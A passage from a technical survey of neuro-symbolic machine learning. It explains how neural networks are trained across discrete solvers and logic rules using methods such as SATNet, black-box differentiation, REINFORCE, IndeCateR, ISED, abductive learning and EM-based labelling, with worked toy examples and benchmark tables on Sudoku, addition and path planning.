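The symmetries are also a form of prior knowledge, but Lim and colleagues found that they can often be inferred from a partly trained SATNet. Early in training, many entries of C already have similar values. An algorithm that looks for such patterns recovered all the symmetries of Sudoku in each of ten trials, and the version of SATNet that used them solved 99.5% of the puzzles. On the Rubik's cube, the algorithm found only some of the symmetries. All of these experiments used exact symbols as input.

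### Reading the learned rules

The rows of S could be read as clauses if they contained only 1, −1 and 0, but after training they contain arbitrary real numbers. In *Learning Reliable Logical Rules with SATNet*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) tried to recover the rules of 4×4 Sudoku from a trained layer that solved 99.89% of its test puzzles. They rounded S to 1, −1 and 0 using every possible threshold and gave each resulting set of clauses to an exact solver, which solved no puzzles with any of the sets.

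They also wrote the correct rules of 4×4 Sudoku into the matrix S, but SATNet then solved only 53.95% of the puzzles, far fewer than with the matrix it had learned.

For some rules, S written this way gives no information about which assignments obey the rule. For example, the rule that c is true exactly when a and b differ requires four clauses of three literals. With the squared totals from before, a clause adds 16 to the objective if none of its literals is true, 4 if one is true, 0 if two are, and 4 if all three are. An assignment that obeys the rule makes one or three literals true in every clause, so its total is 4 × 4 = 16. An assignment that breaks the rule violates one clause and makes two literals true in each of the others, so its total is also 16. The objective is therefore the same for every assignment, and every off-diagonal weight in SᵀS is zero.

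Li and colleagues therefore read the rules from the weights in C instead. The objective multiplies each weight by the dot product of two vectors, so a negative weight favours equal values and a positive weight favours different ones. For "if a, then b", C has negative weights for the pairs (a, b) and (b, ⊤) and a positive weight of the same size for (a, ⊤). An assignment then scores one point if a equals b, one point if b is true, and minus one point if a is true. The three assignments that obey the rule score 1, and the one that breaks it scores −1. Li and colleagues prove that such weighted equalities can express any rule in propositional logic, given enough auxiliary variables. They then translate the equalities into weighted MaxSAT, which standard solvers accept.

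On 4×4 Sudoku, an exact solver using the extracted rules solved every test puzzle. Li and colleagues also verified that these rules give the correct answer for every 4×4 puzzle with a unique solution, so the layer's remaining errors on these puzzles came from approximate solving. A variant called SATNet*, which learns C directly and sets small weights to zero, produced a matrix with about 53% zeros and gave the same results.

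On 9×9 Sudoku, the extracted formula had hundreds of thousands of clauses, and two solvers failed to verify it within hours. SATNet solved 88.3% of the puzzles in this test. Li and colleagues rounded each variable separately, whereas the original code picks one digit for each cell. They could still compare the layer's wrong grids with the true solutions, and the true solution always scored higher under the extracted rules and their learned weights. However, some third grid that nobody has checked could score higher than both.

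## Estimating a gradient when the solver stays discrete

SATNet gets its gradient by replacing the discrete problem with a smooth one, and the smooth solver can give wrong answers even when its rules are right. A designer can also keep an ordinary solver and estimate the network's gradient another way. Marra and colleagues call it a common misconception in the field that the symbolic component must be differentiable, since only the network's parameters need a gradient. DPNL, for example, uses an oracle that need not be differentiable, but the probability it adds up is still a smooth function of the network's outputs. Other systems use the solver to infer labels for the symbols and train the network on those labels.

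Other methods run the solver as a black box on chosen inputs and estimate a gradient from its answers. The solver's answer on the forward pass stays exact, and some of these methods work with any program. But the gradient is that of a substitute function or contains random noise, and every update requires one or more solver runs.

### The straight-through estimator

The straight-through estimator uses argmax on the forward pass, so the solver receives discrete symbols. On the backward pass, it treats argmax as if it had returned the probabilities unchanged, which gives argmax a derivative of 1 instead of 0. Each training example takes one solver run.

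The gradient still has to pass through the solver, which addition allows because a sum is an ordinary arithmetic function of the digits. In the toy example, argmax gives "1" for both images, so the sum is 2, while the label is 3. With squared error as the loss, raising either digit lowers the loss. After backpropagation through the softmax, the score for "2" has a gradient of −0.48 in image A and −0.595 in image B. A step of size 1 on the scores makes "2" the most probable digit in both images, so the sum changes from 2 to 4. Changing only one of the digits would have given the correct sum.

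The estimate is biased because it is the gradient of a system that passes probabilities to the solver, while the real system passes symbols. It also relies on the digits being quantities that can go up or down. If the symbols are categories and the solver is a set of logical rules, there is no arithmetic to differentiate.

Gumbel-Softmax, a popular related method, replaces a discrete random choice with a smoothed one, and a temperature setting controls how close the two are. This does not help if the solver's output changes only in jumps, because Gumbel-Softmax always returns a zero gradient when the function that follows it has a zero derivative almost everywhere (De Smet, Sansone and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2023, *Differentiable Sampling of Categorical Distributions Using the CatLog-Derivative Trick*).

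### Black-box differentiation

The method of Vlastelica and colleagues works for solvers that minimise a cost. The network outputs a list of costs w, such as the cost of crossing each tile of a map. The solver returns the permitted solution ŷ with the lowest total cost w·y, where y contains a 1 for each tile on the path and a 0 for every other tile. The backward pass takes three steps:

1. Shift the costs in the direction that penalises the error: w′ = w + λ · ∂L/∂y
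2. Run the solver again: y′ = solver(w′)
3. Return the gradient (y′ − ŷ) / λ

Suppose a map offers two routes, one over sand and one over grass. The network assigns them costs of 2 and 3, so the solver picks sand, but the label is grass. The loss counts the wrong entries in y, so its derivative is +1 for sand and −1 for grass. With λ = 1, the shifted costs are 3 and 2, so the solver now picks grass. The difference between the two solutions gives a gradient of −1 on the cost of sand and +1 on the cost of grass. Gradient descent raises the cost of sand and lowers the cost of grass.

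With λ = 0.2, the shifted costs would be 2.2 and 2.8, so the solver would pick sand again and the gradient would be zero. The true loss is a step that drops from 2 to 0 at the point where grass becomes cheaper than sand. Black-box differentiation replaces the step with a ramp, which starts where sand is cheaper by 2λ and reaches zero where the costs are equal. A larger λ makes the ramp longer and flatter, so more inputs receive a nonzero gradient, but it matches the true loss less closely. Vlastelica and colleagues prove that in general the method returns the exact gradient of a continuous piecewise linear function. They used λ between about 10 and 20 and report that the exact value mattered little.

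Each update runs the solver twice, once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass, however many costs the network outputs. The total cost must be linear in w, as it is in shortest paths, the travelling salesman problem, matching and integer programming. The solver must also find the true optimum, since an approximate solver breaks some of the guarantees.

Vlastelica and colleagues tested the method on terrain maps from the game Warcraft II. The network received a picture of a map and output a cost for every tile, and Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, found the cheapest path. Each of the 10,000 training maps came with its shortest path as the label and no tile costs. A path counted as correct if its total cost was the lowest possible. A ResNet18, a standard image network, had to predict the path directly:

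| Map size | Network with Dijkstra's algorithm | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| 12×12 | 96.0% | 23.0% |
| 18×18 | 94.4% | 0.7% |
| 24×24 | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| 30×30 | 94.0% | 0.0% |

The ResNet18 got at least 95% of its training maps right at every size, so it had memorised them.

In a second test, the input was a set of flags from a fixed list of 100 countries, and the label was the shortest round trip through their capitals. The network placed each flag on a globe, and a commercial solver computed the shortest tour through those positions. With 40 flags, the system found the correct tour for 96.7% of new sets. The learned positions of ten capitals in Southeast Asia and Australia matched the real ones, but only up to a rotation, because the tours do not determine how the globe is rotated.

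These labels contain far more information than a sum of digits. The label for a path across a 30×30 map specifies whether the path crosses each of the 900 tiles. The experiments show that the gradient works when the label is a complete solution, but they do not show how it performs when the label is a single number or bit.

### Perturbing the solver's input

Black-box differentiation gives no gradient when the shift is too small to change the solution. Implicit maximum likelihood estimation (I-MLE), a method from 2021, adds random noise to the solver's input so that some draws fall close to a switching point. It works with scores θ, which the solver maximises, so a score is the negative of a cost. For each draw of noise ε, it computes

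z = solver(θ + ε)

z′ = solver(θ − λ · ∂L/∂z + ε)

gradient on θ ≈ (z − z′) / λ

and averages the result over the draws. Each draw takes two solver runs. Without noise, the formula reduces to black-box differentiation.

In the route example, the scores are −2 for sand and −3 for grass. With a suitable type of noise, the solver picks sand in 73% of draws and grass in 27%, as a softmax of the scores would give. With λ = 0.2, black-box differentiation returned zero. With noise, the shift lowers the share of sand to 64.6%, so about 8.5% of draws change from sand to grass and the average gradient is nonzero.

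The noise gives the scores a probabilistic meaning that plain black-box differentiation lacks, but only if the perturbed solver picks each solution with the right probability. *Adaptive Perturbation-Based Gradient Estimation for Discrete Latent Variable Models* (2022) points out that this is generally impossible for complex problems, so the noise is only approximate and biases the gradient. I-MLE is also sensitive to the step size λ, and the paper proposes a version that adapts λ.

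### Sampling symbols and rewarding hits

The score-function estimator, which reinforcement learning calls REINFORCE, needs no costs and no structure in the solver. It draws symbols from the network's probabilities, runs the solver on them and checks the answer. Let f(z) be 1 if the solver returns the label and 0 otherwise. The average of f(z) over all possible draws is the probability of the right answer, p(y | x). The logarithm rule from exact training makes the gradient of that average an average as well, so N samples can estimate it:

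∂p(y | x)/∂θ ≈ (1/N) Σₙ f(zₙ) · ∂log p(zₙ | x)/∂θ

Only the network's own probabilities need a derivative. An update takes N solver runs and raises the probability of whichever symbols produced the label.

In the toy addition, 34.5% of samples add up to the label, 3, and the rest contribute nothing. The estimate is unbiased, so the average over many samples converges to the gradient of p(y | x), but a single sample is very noisy. For the score for "2" in image B, the true gradient is 0.089 and the standard deviation of a one-sample estimate is 0.31. Reducing the standard deviation to a tenth of the gradient takes about 1,200 samples, whereas enumerating all nine pairs of digits gives the exact gradient.

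Training on −log p(y | x) also requires dividing by p(y | x), which has to be estimated from the same samples. A ratio of two such estimates is usually biased, and if no sample produces the label y, the ratio is zero divided by zero.

The standard way to reduce noise is to subtract a baseline, such as the average reward of the other samples, from each reward. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Failed samples now contribute to the gradient estimate by lowering the probability of the symbols that caused the failure. With a baseline of 0.345, the variance for the score above falls by almost half.

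A baseline is no help when every sample fails, since all the rewards are zero and so is their average. Failure soon becomes the rule as a problem grows. Suppose an untrained network gives every digit a probability of 0.1 and the task is to add two numbers. Even for the label that is easiest to hit, the shares are:

| Digits per number | Samples that hit the label | Chance that 100 samples include a hit |
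|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 63% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1% |

With four-digit numbers and 100 solver runs per example, at least 99 of every 100 training examples would teach the network nothing.

In *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Architecture for Image-to-Image Reasoning Tasks*, Agarwal, Shenoy and Mausam (2021) describe a system that reads a picture of a maze or Sudoku, passes the symbols to an ordinary solver and draws the solution as a new picture. The only label is a picture of the solved puzzle. Ordinary backpropagation trains the network that draws, and a score-function estimate based on the quality of the drawing trains the network that reads. Rewards were so rare that existing refinements of the estimator did not work, so they developed their own rule for choosing samples. On some tasks the system learned nothing without it.

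### Trying every value of one symbol

De Smet and colleagues reduce the noise by sampling less. Their estimator, IndeCateR, takes the symbols one at a time. For each symbol d, it samples all the others and then tries every possible value k of symbol d:

∂p(y | x)/∂θ ≈ Σ_d Σ_k ∂p_d(k)/∂θ · (1/N) Σₙ f(k, the other symbols in sample n)

In the toy example, the estimator handles image A by drawing a digit for image B and running the solver with A set to 0, 1 and 2. If the digit for B is 1 or 2, which happens in 80% of draws, exactly one value of A gives the sum 3. For image B, the estimator draws a digit for A instead, and in 90% of draws one value of B gives the sum 3. When both digits are drawn, the sum is 3 in 34.5% of draws.

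De Smet and colleagues prove that IndeCateR is unbiased and that its variance is never higher than REINFORCE's for the same number of samples. IndeCateR assumes the network predicts the symbols independently, though they also derive a version for dependent symbols. With D symbols of K values each and N samples, an update takes D × K × N solver runs. In the toy example, one sample takes six runs and cuts the variance of the gradient estimate for the score of "2" in image B to about a third. REINFORCE could use the same six runs for six samples and cut its variance to a sixth, so it is more efficient on a problem this small.

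On functions small enough to compute the gradient exactly, IndeCateR with a single sample had a variance orders of magnitude lower than that of competitors with 1,000 samples, even though it called the function fewer times. De Smet and colleagues then trained a digit network on sums of 4, 8, 12 and 16 MNIST digits, with ten samples per digit, which took 1,600 solver runs for the 16-digit sum. Only the version that drew fresh samples for each digit consistently learned the 16-digit task. REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline did not, although it had as many solver runs.

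### Summarising an arbitrary program

*Data-Efficient Learning with Neural Programs* (Solko-Breslin, Choi and colleagues, 2024) introduces ISED, an algorithm named after its four steps: infer, sample, estimate and descend. When the solver returns a wrong answer, ISED uses that answer, while REINFORCE and IndeCateR ignore it. The solver can be ordinary Python code or a prompt to a language model.

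Suppose ISED has drawn the pairs (1, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 1) from the network's predictions for the toy example. Running the program on them gives the answers 3, 2 and 3. ISED treats these results as a logic program with three rules, such as "if A is 1 and B is 2, the sum is 3". For each answer, it adds up the probabilities of the pairs that produce it, which gives 0.21 + 0.135 = 0.345 for the sum 3 and 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27 for the sum 2. The loss compares these totals, after rescaling, with a target of 1 for the sum 3 and 0 for every other sum. Backpropagation therefore raises the probabilities of the pairs that give the right answer and lowers those of the pairs that give the wrong one. ISED can also use minimum and maximum in place of multiplication and addition, as Scallop's max-min tags do.

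The totals are only rough estimates of probabilities. ISED counts a pair twice if it draws it twice, so probable pairs get too much weight, and pairs it never draws get none.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues compared ISED with other methods on 16 tasks, allowing 100 program runs per training example and averaging over ten runs of the experiment. Selected accuracies, in percent, were:

| Task | DeepProbLog | Scallop | A-NeSI | REINFORCE | IndeCateR | ISED |
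|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 95.1 | 91.2 | 96.7 | 74.5 | 96.5 | 80.3 |
| Sum of four digits | timed out | 80.1 | 78.1 | 13.8 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
| Handwritten formulas | timed out | 96.7 | 3.1 | 88.3 | 95.1 | 97.3 |
| Leaf species, decision tree | 39.7 | 81.1 | 78.8 | 40.2 | 78.7 | 82.3 |
| Leaf species, GPT-4 | not possible | not possible | 72.4 | 53.8 | 69.2 | 80.0 |
| Type of room, GPT-4 | not possible | not possible | 61.5 | 12.2 | 12.7 | 68.6 |
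| Visual Sudoku | timed out | timed out | 26.4 | 79.1 | 66.5 | 80.3 |

A black-box method can handle tasks that DeepProbLog and Scallop cannot express, such as the two GPT-4 tasks, which involve no logic program. The leaf task matches the one in DPNL's tests, except that GPT-4 replaces the decision tree and names the species from the traits that the network predicts. In the room task, a network lists the objects in a photograph and GPT-4 names the most likely type of room. ISED beat a purely neural classifier by 3.8 points on the leaves and by 31.4 points on the rooms. However, one pass through the 330 leaf photographs takes up to 33,000 prompts, unless the system stores and reuses GPT-4's answers.

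ISED did worse on sums of two digits than on sums of four, which suggests that some of its ten runs on the easier task went badly. On visual Sudoku, every method started from a pretrained digit reader, so the scores measure how well each method fine-tunes that reader.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues also varied the number of program runs on longer sums. IndeCateR+ in this table is the version adapted to long sums, which draws fresh samples for each digit:

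| Digits in the sum | Runs per example | REINFORCE | IndeCateR | IndeCateR+ | ISED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80 | 8.3% | 5.4% | 10.2% | 87.3% |
| 8 | 800 | 8.3% | 89.6% | 88.6% | 87.7% |
| 12 | 120 | 7.5% | 4.6% | 6.8% | 85.7% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 8.2% | 77.9% | 86.9% | 86.7% |
| 16 | 160 | 5.1% | 1.2% | 4.2% | 6.5% |
| 16 | 1,600 | 6.3% | 5.2% | 83.5% | 8.1% |

With few runs, only ISED learned the sums of 8 and 12 digits. With 16 digits, it failed even with 1,600 runs, while IndeCateR+ came close to the 85% that a digit reader with 99% accuracy per digit would achieve. Solko-Breslin and colleagues call this difficulty with many symbols ISED's main limitation and suggest better sampling as the remedy.

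### Proof checkers as the source of reward

The largest systems that learn across a discrete interface use reinforcement learning, with a proof checker or solver supplying the reward. A language model writes a proof, and a checker such as Lean accepts or rejects it. In the notation above, z is the text of the proof, and f(z) is 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 otherwise. The model assigns a probability to each token it writes, so the derivative of log p(z | x) is easy to compute. The method doesn't need a derivative of the checker. With this reward and no baseline, a REINFORCE update amounts to training the model on its own accepted proofs.

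The best-known example is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving mathematical statements in Lean, published in *Nature* in 2026. Marra and colleagues cite it as a prominent case of neural generation and symbolic verification in complementary roles. AlphaProof uses the network to guide a search through possible proof steps, rather than relying on plain sampling, and learns from the outcomes. But as in REINFORCE, the learning signal crosses the symbolic boundary as a verdict on an attempt.

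Random text is practically never a valid proof, so a randomly initialized network would face a far worse version of the four-digit addition problem. A pretrained language model avoids this because it already writes plausible proofs of easy statements. Search and easier practice problems raise the success rate further. Sun and Meel have the same advantage when they train language models to write solver programs, and their reward also gives partial credit.

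A checker's verdict is also more informative than a correct sum. In the toy addition, REINFORCE gives (2, 1) and (1, 2) the same reward, whichever pair the images show. A checker avoids this ambiguity by examining the proof itself, so any proof it accepts is valid. Mistranslation remains a risk, because a correct proof of a mistranslated statement earns the full reward.

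## Using the solver to produce training labels

The reward in a score-function estimator is 1 or 0, and a 0 doesn't show which symbols would have been right. Many solvers can work backwards from the rules and the correct answer to find symbols that would produce it. The network then trains on those symbols as labels, using ordinary classification, so no gradient has to pass through the solver.

Several sets of symbols often fit the same answer, and these methods differ mainly in how they turn those sets into a training label.

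### Revising symbols that break the rules

Abduction is reasoning from an observation to a possible explanation of it. In abductive learning, as *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) describes it, the network first outputs its most probable symbols, and a reasoning program checks whether they lead to the correct answer y under the rules. If they don't, the program revises them in two steps:

1. Abduction: find every set of symbols z that yields y under the rules.
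2. Selection: choose the set that agrees best with the network's probabilities.

In the toy addition, the most probable reading is (1, 1), which adds up to 2 instead of 3. Abduction returns (1, 2) and (2, 1). Selection picks (1, 2) because the network gives it the higher probability, 0.21 against 0.135. The network then trains on "1" for image A and "2" for image B as if they were human labels. In this example, the gradient is the same as Scallop's with one proof.

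Dai, Xu and colleagues demonstrated the approach on handwritten equations in 2019. According to *Handling Noisy Labels via One-Step Abductive Multi-Target Learning* (2020), their system outperformed the best deep learning models of the time. The training loop usually needs a reasonably good initial network. In the general procedure described in *Adaptive Data-Knowledge Alignment in Genetic Perturbation Prediction* (2025), which applies abductive learning to genetics, a network pretrained on labelled data predicts symbols for unlabelled data, the rules correct them, and the network trains on the corrections. The cycle repeats until the predictions stabilise or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

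With long inputs, choosing which symbols to revise becomes a search problem in itself, since even a five-symbol equation has 31 subsets of symbols that could be wrong. In *A Smooth Transition Between Induction and Deduction*, Jia, Han and colleagues (2025) keep the trusted readings as constants, turn the doubtful ones into variables, and use the rules to infer their values. Suppose the network reads "2 + 8 = 5". If only the 8 is doubtful, it must be a 3 under the rules. If both the 8 and the 5 are doubtful, many completions satisfy the rules, and the label becomes a guess. As Seibt and colleagues point out, the network's probabilities affect only which symbols change, and the reasoning itself stays deterministic.

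### Using the posterior as the label

Seibt and colleagues keep all the sets of symbols that fit and weight them by probability. Their method, EM-NeSy, applies the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which Dempster, Laird and Rubin published in 1977 for fitting models with unobserved variables. Here the unobserved variables are the symbols. Each round has two steps:

E-step: ℓ(z) = p(z | x, y) = p(z | x) · p(y | z) / p(y | x)

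M-step: lower −Σ_z ℓ(z) · log p(z | x), with ℓ(z) held constant

The E-step uses the solver to compute the posterior over symbols. The M-step trains the network as an ordinary classifier with that posterior as the label, so backpropagation runs only through the network.

In the toy example, the E-step labels image A as "1" with weight 0.609 and "2" with weight 0.391, and image B with the weights swapped. If the M-step ran to completion, the network's probabilities would equal these weights, and the probability of the right answer would rise from 0.345 to 0.524. Classical EM guarantees this probability never falls. EM-NeSy instead computes the posterior for a small batch of examples, takes one gradient step and moves on to the next batch.

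Seibt and colleagues prove that, if the posterior is exact, this step is the same one end-to-end training would take, because the end-to-end gradient is already an average weighted by the posterior. The two gradients are equal only at the parameters for which the solver computed the posterior. A variant called Multi-M EM takes several steps with each posterior, which saves solver runs but leaves the label slightly out of date after the first step.

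EM-NeSy adds little if a system already has an arithmetic circuit, since one backward pass through the circuit produces the posteriors. It helps with solvers that reach their answer over many rounds, such as belief propagation, which passes messages (tables of probabilities) between related variables. Differentiating through belief propagation requires storing or recomputing the messages from every round, while EM-NeSy needs only the final probabilities.

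### Approximating the posterior

Since the E-step needs no derivative, any method that estimates a posterior works. Hard EM uses the single most probable set of symbols that fits the answer, much as abductive learning does. Rejection sampling draws symbols from the network's predictions and keeps the draws that give the right answer. Training on these draws gives the REINFORCE gradient divided by the estimated probability of the right answer, and like REINFORCE, it fails when almost no draw gives that answer.

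Seibt and colleagues therefore also try approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), which gives partial credit to samples that break some of the rules. For Sudoku, the program samples a grid from the network's predictions and weights each cell by the share of its rules that it obeys. A cell in a 9×9 grid must differ from 20 others, so a sampled 7 that clashes with three of them gets a weight proportional to 17/20. Because grids that break the rules still count, the labels do not approach the true posterior even with unlimited samples.

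*EXPLAIN, AGREE, LEARN* (Verreet, De Smet and colleagues, 2024) introduces EXAL, a method that samples symbols from the rules instead of from the network, so every sample fits the answer. The method has three steps, named in the title.

EXPLAIN uses a randomised version of DPLL, the classic search algorithm behind SAT solvers. It fills in every value that the formula forces, picks a value for another variable at random, and backtracks if the formula can no longer be true. AGREE then weights each set of symbols by the network's probability for it, divided by the total probability of all the sets drawn. LEARN trains the network on the weighted sets with cross-entropy.

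The running example is a self-driving car that should brake for a pedestrian, for a red light, or when it drives too fast near a crosswalk. Of the 16 combinations of the four symbols, 13 fit the training label "brake" and only three fit "don't brake", so a few draws can find all three.

The total probability of the sampled sets equals the true probability of the answer if the sample contains every set that fits, and is too low otherwise. The approximation is therefore biased, although Verreet and colleagues call it unbiased. Scallop's top-k proofs also give a lower bound when the rules contain no negation. But Scallop keeps the proofs to which the network already gives the highest probability, while EXAL's samples don't depend on the network, so they are less likely to reinforce its early mistakes.

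The samples can still mislead the network. In the toy example, a sample that contains only (2, 1) trains the network on exactly those digits. With long numbers, a small sample will rarely include the right pair. Verreet and colleagues therefore make EXPLAIN less likely to repeat earlier choices, since a more varied sample gives a tighter bound.

### Results on addition, Sudoku and paths

Seibt and colleagues compared these methods on addition with numbers of 4, 15 and 100 digits. DeepStochLog, in the table, is an exact system based on compiled circuits. Each cell gives the accuracy, with training minutes in brackets:

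| Method | 4 digits | 15 digits | 100 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-NeSI | 93.3% (26) | 55.9% (58) | numerical overflow |
| EXAL | 90.7% (4.2) | 62.6% (42) | 6.7% (372) |
| DeepStochLog | 92.7% | timed out | timed out |
| Belief propagation, end-to-end | 92.2% (2.2) | 72.8% (7.9) | 11.6% (36) |
| Belief propagation, EM | 92.5% (1.3) | 74.9% (2.0) | 9.2% (8.5) |
| Belief propagation, hard EM | 33.4% (1.3) | 30.4% (2.4) | 0% (13) |

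The two exact versions of belief propagation were about equally accurate, as the theorem predicts. The accuracy gap at 100 digits is well within the variation between runs. EM was about four times as fast on the longer numbers and cut peak memory at 100 digits from 90.6 GB to 35.5 GB.

Belief propagation, which in effect tracks carries, is exact here because the graph connecting the digits, carries and digits of the sum contains no loops. The low accuracy at 100 digits is compatible with successful learning, because each example contains 200 images and a sum counts as correct only if the whole number is right. If errors are independent, 9.2% corresponds to a network that reads about 98.8% of digits correctly, close to the 99% implied by the results on shorter numbers. The network reached this level from only 250 training sums.

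Hard EM failed on the same task with the same solver. With four digits, the standard deviation of its accuracy across runs was 33 points. Seibt and colleagues attribute the failure to the bias of committing to one set of symbols. The set an untrained network rates most probable is almost always wrong, and hard EM trains on it as though it were certain. Abductive learning carries the same risk when it starts without pretraining.

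The second comparison covers Sudoku grids that the system must classify as valid or invalid, and shortest paths on Warcraft maps:

| Method | Sudoku 4×4 | Sudoku 9×9 | Paths 12×12 | Paths 30×30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-NeSI | 87.2% (46) | 59.2% (73) | 99.0% (439) | 67.6% (1,597) |
| Scallop | 75.0% (1.5) | timed out | not run | not run |
| Exact, compiled circuits | 86.7% | timed out | 78.2% | timed out |
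| I-MLE | not run | not run | 95.3% (27) | 93.4% (228) |
| EXAL | not run | not run | 94.2% (11) | 80.9% (84) |
| Belief propagation, end-to-end | 87.8% (38) | 50% | not run | not run |
| Belief propagation, EM | 89.7% (21) | 50% | not run | not run |
| ABC sampling, EM | 86.3% (1.4) | 53.3% (8.2) | 98.8% (7.3) | 69.6% (8.4) |

Some of these figures come from the methods' original papers, including all of EXAL's on paths, so its times refer to a different computer.

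ABC sampling came close to the best accuracy on the small problems in a fraction of the time, but it was unreliable on the large ones. Its accuracy on 30×30 maps had a standard deviation of 36 points, while I-MLE was slower but steady. On 9×9 Sudoku, ABC sampling reached 53.3% accuracy, which is barely above chance because half the test grids are valid.

Belief propagation did no better than chance on 9×9 grids, with or without EM. (The paper prints 0.50 in a column of percentages, which must mean 50%.) Each cell belongs to a row, a column and a box, so the graph has many loops, and a message can travel round a loop and be counted again as new evidence. EM removes the need to differentiate the solver, but the labels are only as good as the solver's posterior. Seibt and colleagues give no rule for choosing an approximation, and their results depended on tuning for each task.

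### Labels that confirm themselves

All of these labels depend partly on the network's own predictions, so training can turn a slight preference into certainty. If EM runs to completion on the toy example alone, the label's weight for (1, 2) rises from 0.609 to 0.708, 0.854 and 0.972 in successive rounds. This happens whatever the images show, unless other training examples shift the network's predictions the other way early enough.

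Gao and Jiang (2026), in *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning*, analyse this feedback in a simplified model with yes/no symbols and fixed image features, where each update uses the exact posterior as its label. They consider the probability that the network's predictions satisfy all the training constraints at once. They prove that, if any two sets of symbols that fit the training data differ in at least two places, the predicted symbols stop changing once this probability exceeds one half, as long as the update steps stay within certain limits. This holds even if the optimiser changes, and whether the symbols are right or wrong.

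Before that point, details of the training procedure can determine which symbols the network learns. In their experiments on images, plain gradient descent on small batches and the Adam optimiser led to different symbols when the training data was the same. Gao and Jiang also show that training can get stuck even if the network can satisfy all the constraints only with the correct symbols. The network may keep breaking some constraints and mislabelling some images, because the solver corrects each example separately while the network shares its parameters across all of them.

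### Learning the rules at the same time

Abductive learning, EM-NeSy and EXAL need someone to write the rules. *Neuro-symbolic Learning Yielding Logical Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023; not the Scallop team) presents a method that learns the rules while inferring the symbols that should obey them. Each training round fits the rules to the network's current symbols and the known answers, revises the symbols to fit the rules better, and trains the network on the revised symbols.

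The rules are cardinality constraints, which limit how many variables in a chosen group can be true. "Exactly one of these nine variables is true" is an example. Sudoku needs 324 such constraints, compared with at least 8,829 ordinary clauses. In matrix form, each row of W selects a group with ones and zeros, and b contains the required totals. The revised symbols are

z̄ = argmin_z ‖W(z; y) − b‖² + α‖z − f(x)‖²

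where (z; y) joins the symbols and the known answer into one vector, and f(x) is the network's output. The first term measures how badly the symbols break the rules, and the second measures how far they are from the network's reading. With a very small α, the rules come first and the network's reading only decides between sets of symbols that obey them.

Searching all combinations of true/false values would be slow, so Li and colleagues let the variables take any value from 0 to 1 and add a penalty on values in between. The penalty grows during training until the values are 0 or 1. Each step can then be computed directly from a formula. They use Z3, a solver that extends SAT with arithmetic and other theories, only at test time, to solve new puzzles with the learned rules.

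A second penalty keeps each row of W near its own random starting point. Without it, many rows converge to the same rule. Li and colleagues tested the system on visual Sudoku with the labels of the image cells removed. The table gives the share of test puzzles for which the system both read and solved the whole grid correctly:

| System | SATNet's puzzles | Harder puzzles | Trained on SATNet's, tested on harder |
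|---|---|---|---|
| SATNet | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SATNet with grouped images | 67.3% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Recurrent transformer | 90.5% | 65.7% | 21.3% |
| Li and colleagues, no second penalty | 0% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Li and colleagues | 95.5% | 93.1% | 93.9% |

Once duplicates were removed, the constraints the system had learned were exactly the 324 correct ones, which explains why its accuracy held up on harder puzzles. It also learned from puzzles on which SATNet's digit network stayed at chance. One likely reason is that it fits rules to the symbols and the answers together. The answers contain the correct digits for all the empty cells, so the system can start to learn the rules from them while its readings of the images are still noise.

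In a second test, the system learned to plan paths through street scenes from two collections of driving photographs, Kitti and nuScenes, with example paths as the only labels. On Kitti, 32.8% of its planned paths hit an obstacle, compared with 28.3% for a network trained on labelled obstacles and 54.0% for one that predicted paths directly. On nuScenes, the rates were 57.8%, 52.9% and 68.1%. The system came close to the network trained on labelled obstacles, but both hit obstacles too often to be safe to use.

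Li and colleagues found some of the learned path rules too complex to understand. Solving is also slow, and Z3 took more than two hours for some inputs on a 20×20 map with 800 variables. The method favours rules with fixed totals, so a rule such as "at least one of these" needs auxiliary variables.

### Training without a solver

*Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* (Defresne, Gambardella and colleagues) also learns the rules, but removes the solver from training whenever the training data contain complete solutions. The network outputs a table of costs for every pair of cells. For example, the entry for the values 4 and 7 is the cost of putting a 4 in the first cell and a 7 in the second. In a correct table for two cells in the same row, pairs of equal digits have positive costs and all other pairs have zero cost.

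The total cost of a grid defines its probability, with cheaper grids more probable. Computing that probability exactly would require adding up all 9⁸¹ grids. The pseudo-likelihood, a statistical approximation from 1975, avoids the sum by predicting one cell at a time from all the others:

P(yᵢ = v | other cells) = exp(−Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ(v, yⱼ)) / Σᵤ exp(−Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ(u, yⱼ))

Here Mᵢⱼ is the cost table for cells i and j, and the sum in the denominator has only nine terms. The loss is the negative log of this probability for the correct digit, summed over all cells.

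This loss alone fails completely on Sudoku. Once the network has learned the row rules, it can predict each cell perfectly from the other eight in its row. The gradient then vanishes, so the network never learns the column and box rules, which it needs for puzzles with many empty cells.

The remedy is the Emmental pseudo-log-likelihood (E-PLL), which ignores ten other cells, chosen at random, when predicting each cell. About two thirds of the time, at least one of the ten is in the same row as the predicted cell. The row then leaves more than one digit possible, so the network has to use the column and the box.

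The network learned rules from 100 solved grids, and an exact solver using those rules completed all 1,000 test puzzles. Each puzzle had 17 given digits, the fewest that a Sudoku with a single solution can have. Training took less than four minutes on average. SATNet solved about 86% of puzzles this difficult. A recurrent transformer solved 96.7% after training on 180,000 puzzles, but only about 77% after training on 9,000. A diffusion model, which starts from noise and refines it step by step, solved nearly all easy puzzles but only 0.2% of the difficult ones. The transformer and the diffusion model are small networks trained only on Sudoku, so their scores don't show what large language models can do.

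Defresne and colleagues then turned the learned costs into strict rules, starting with the highest cost and forbidding each pair of values that never occurred in the training data. This produced exactly the 810 pairs of cells that must differ. The perfect score therefore extends to every Sudoku, as long as the solver has time to finish.

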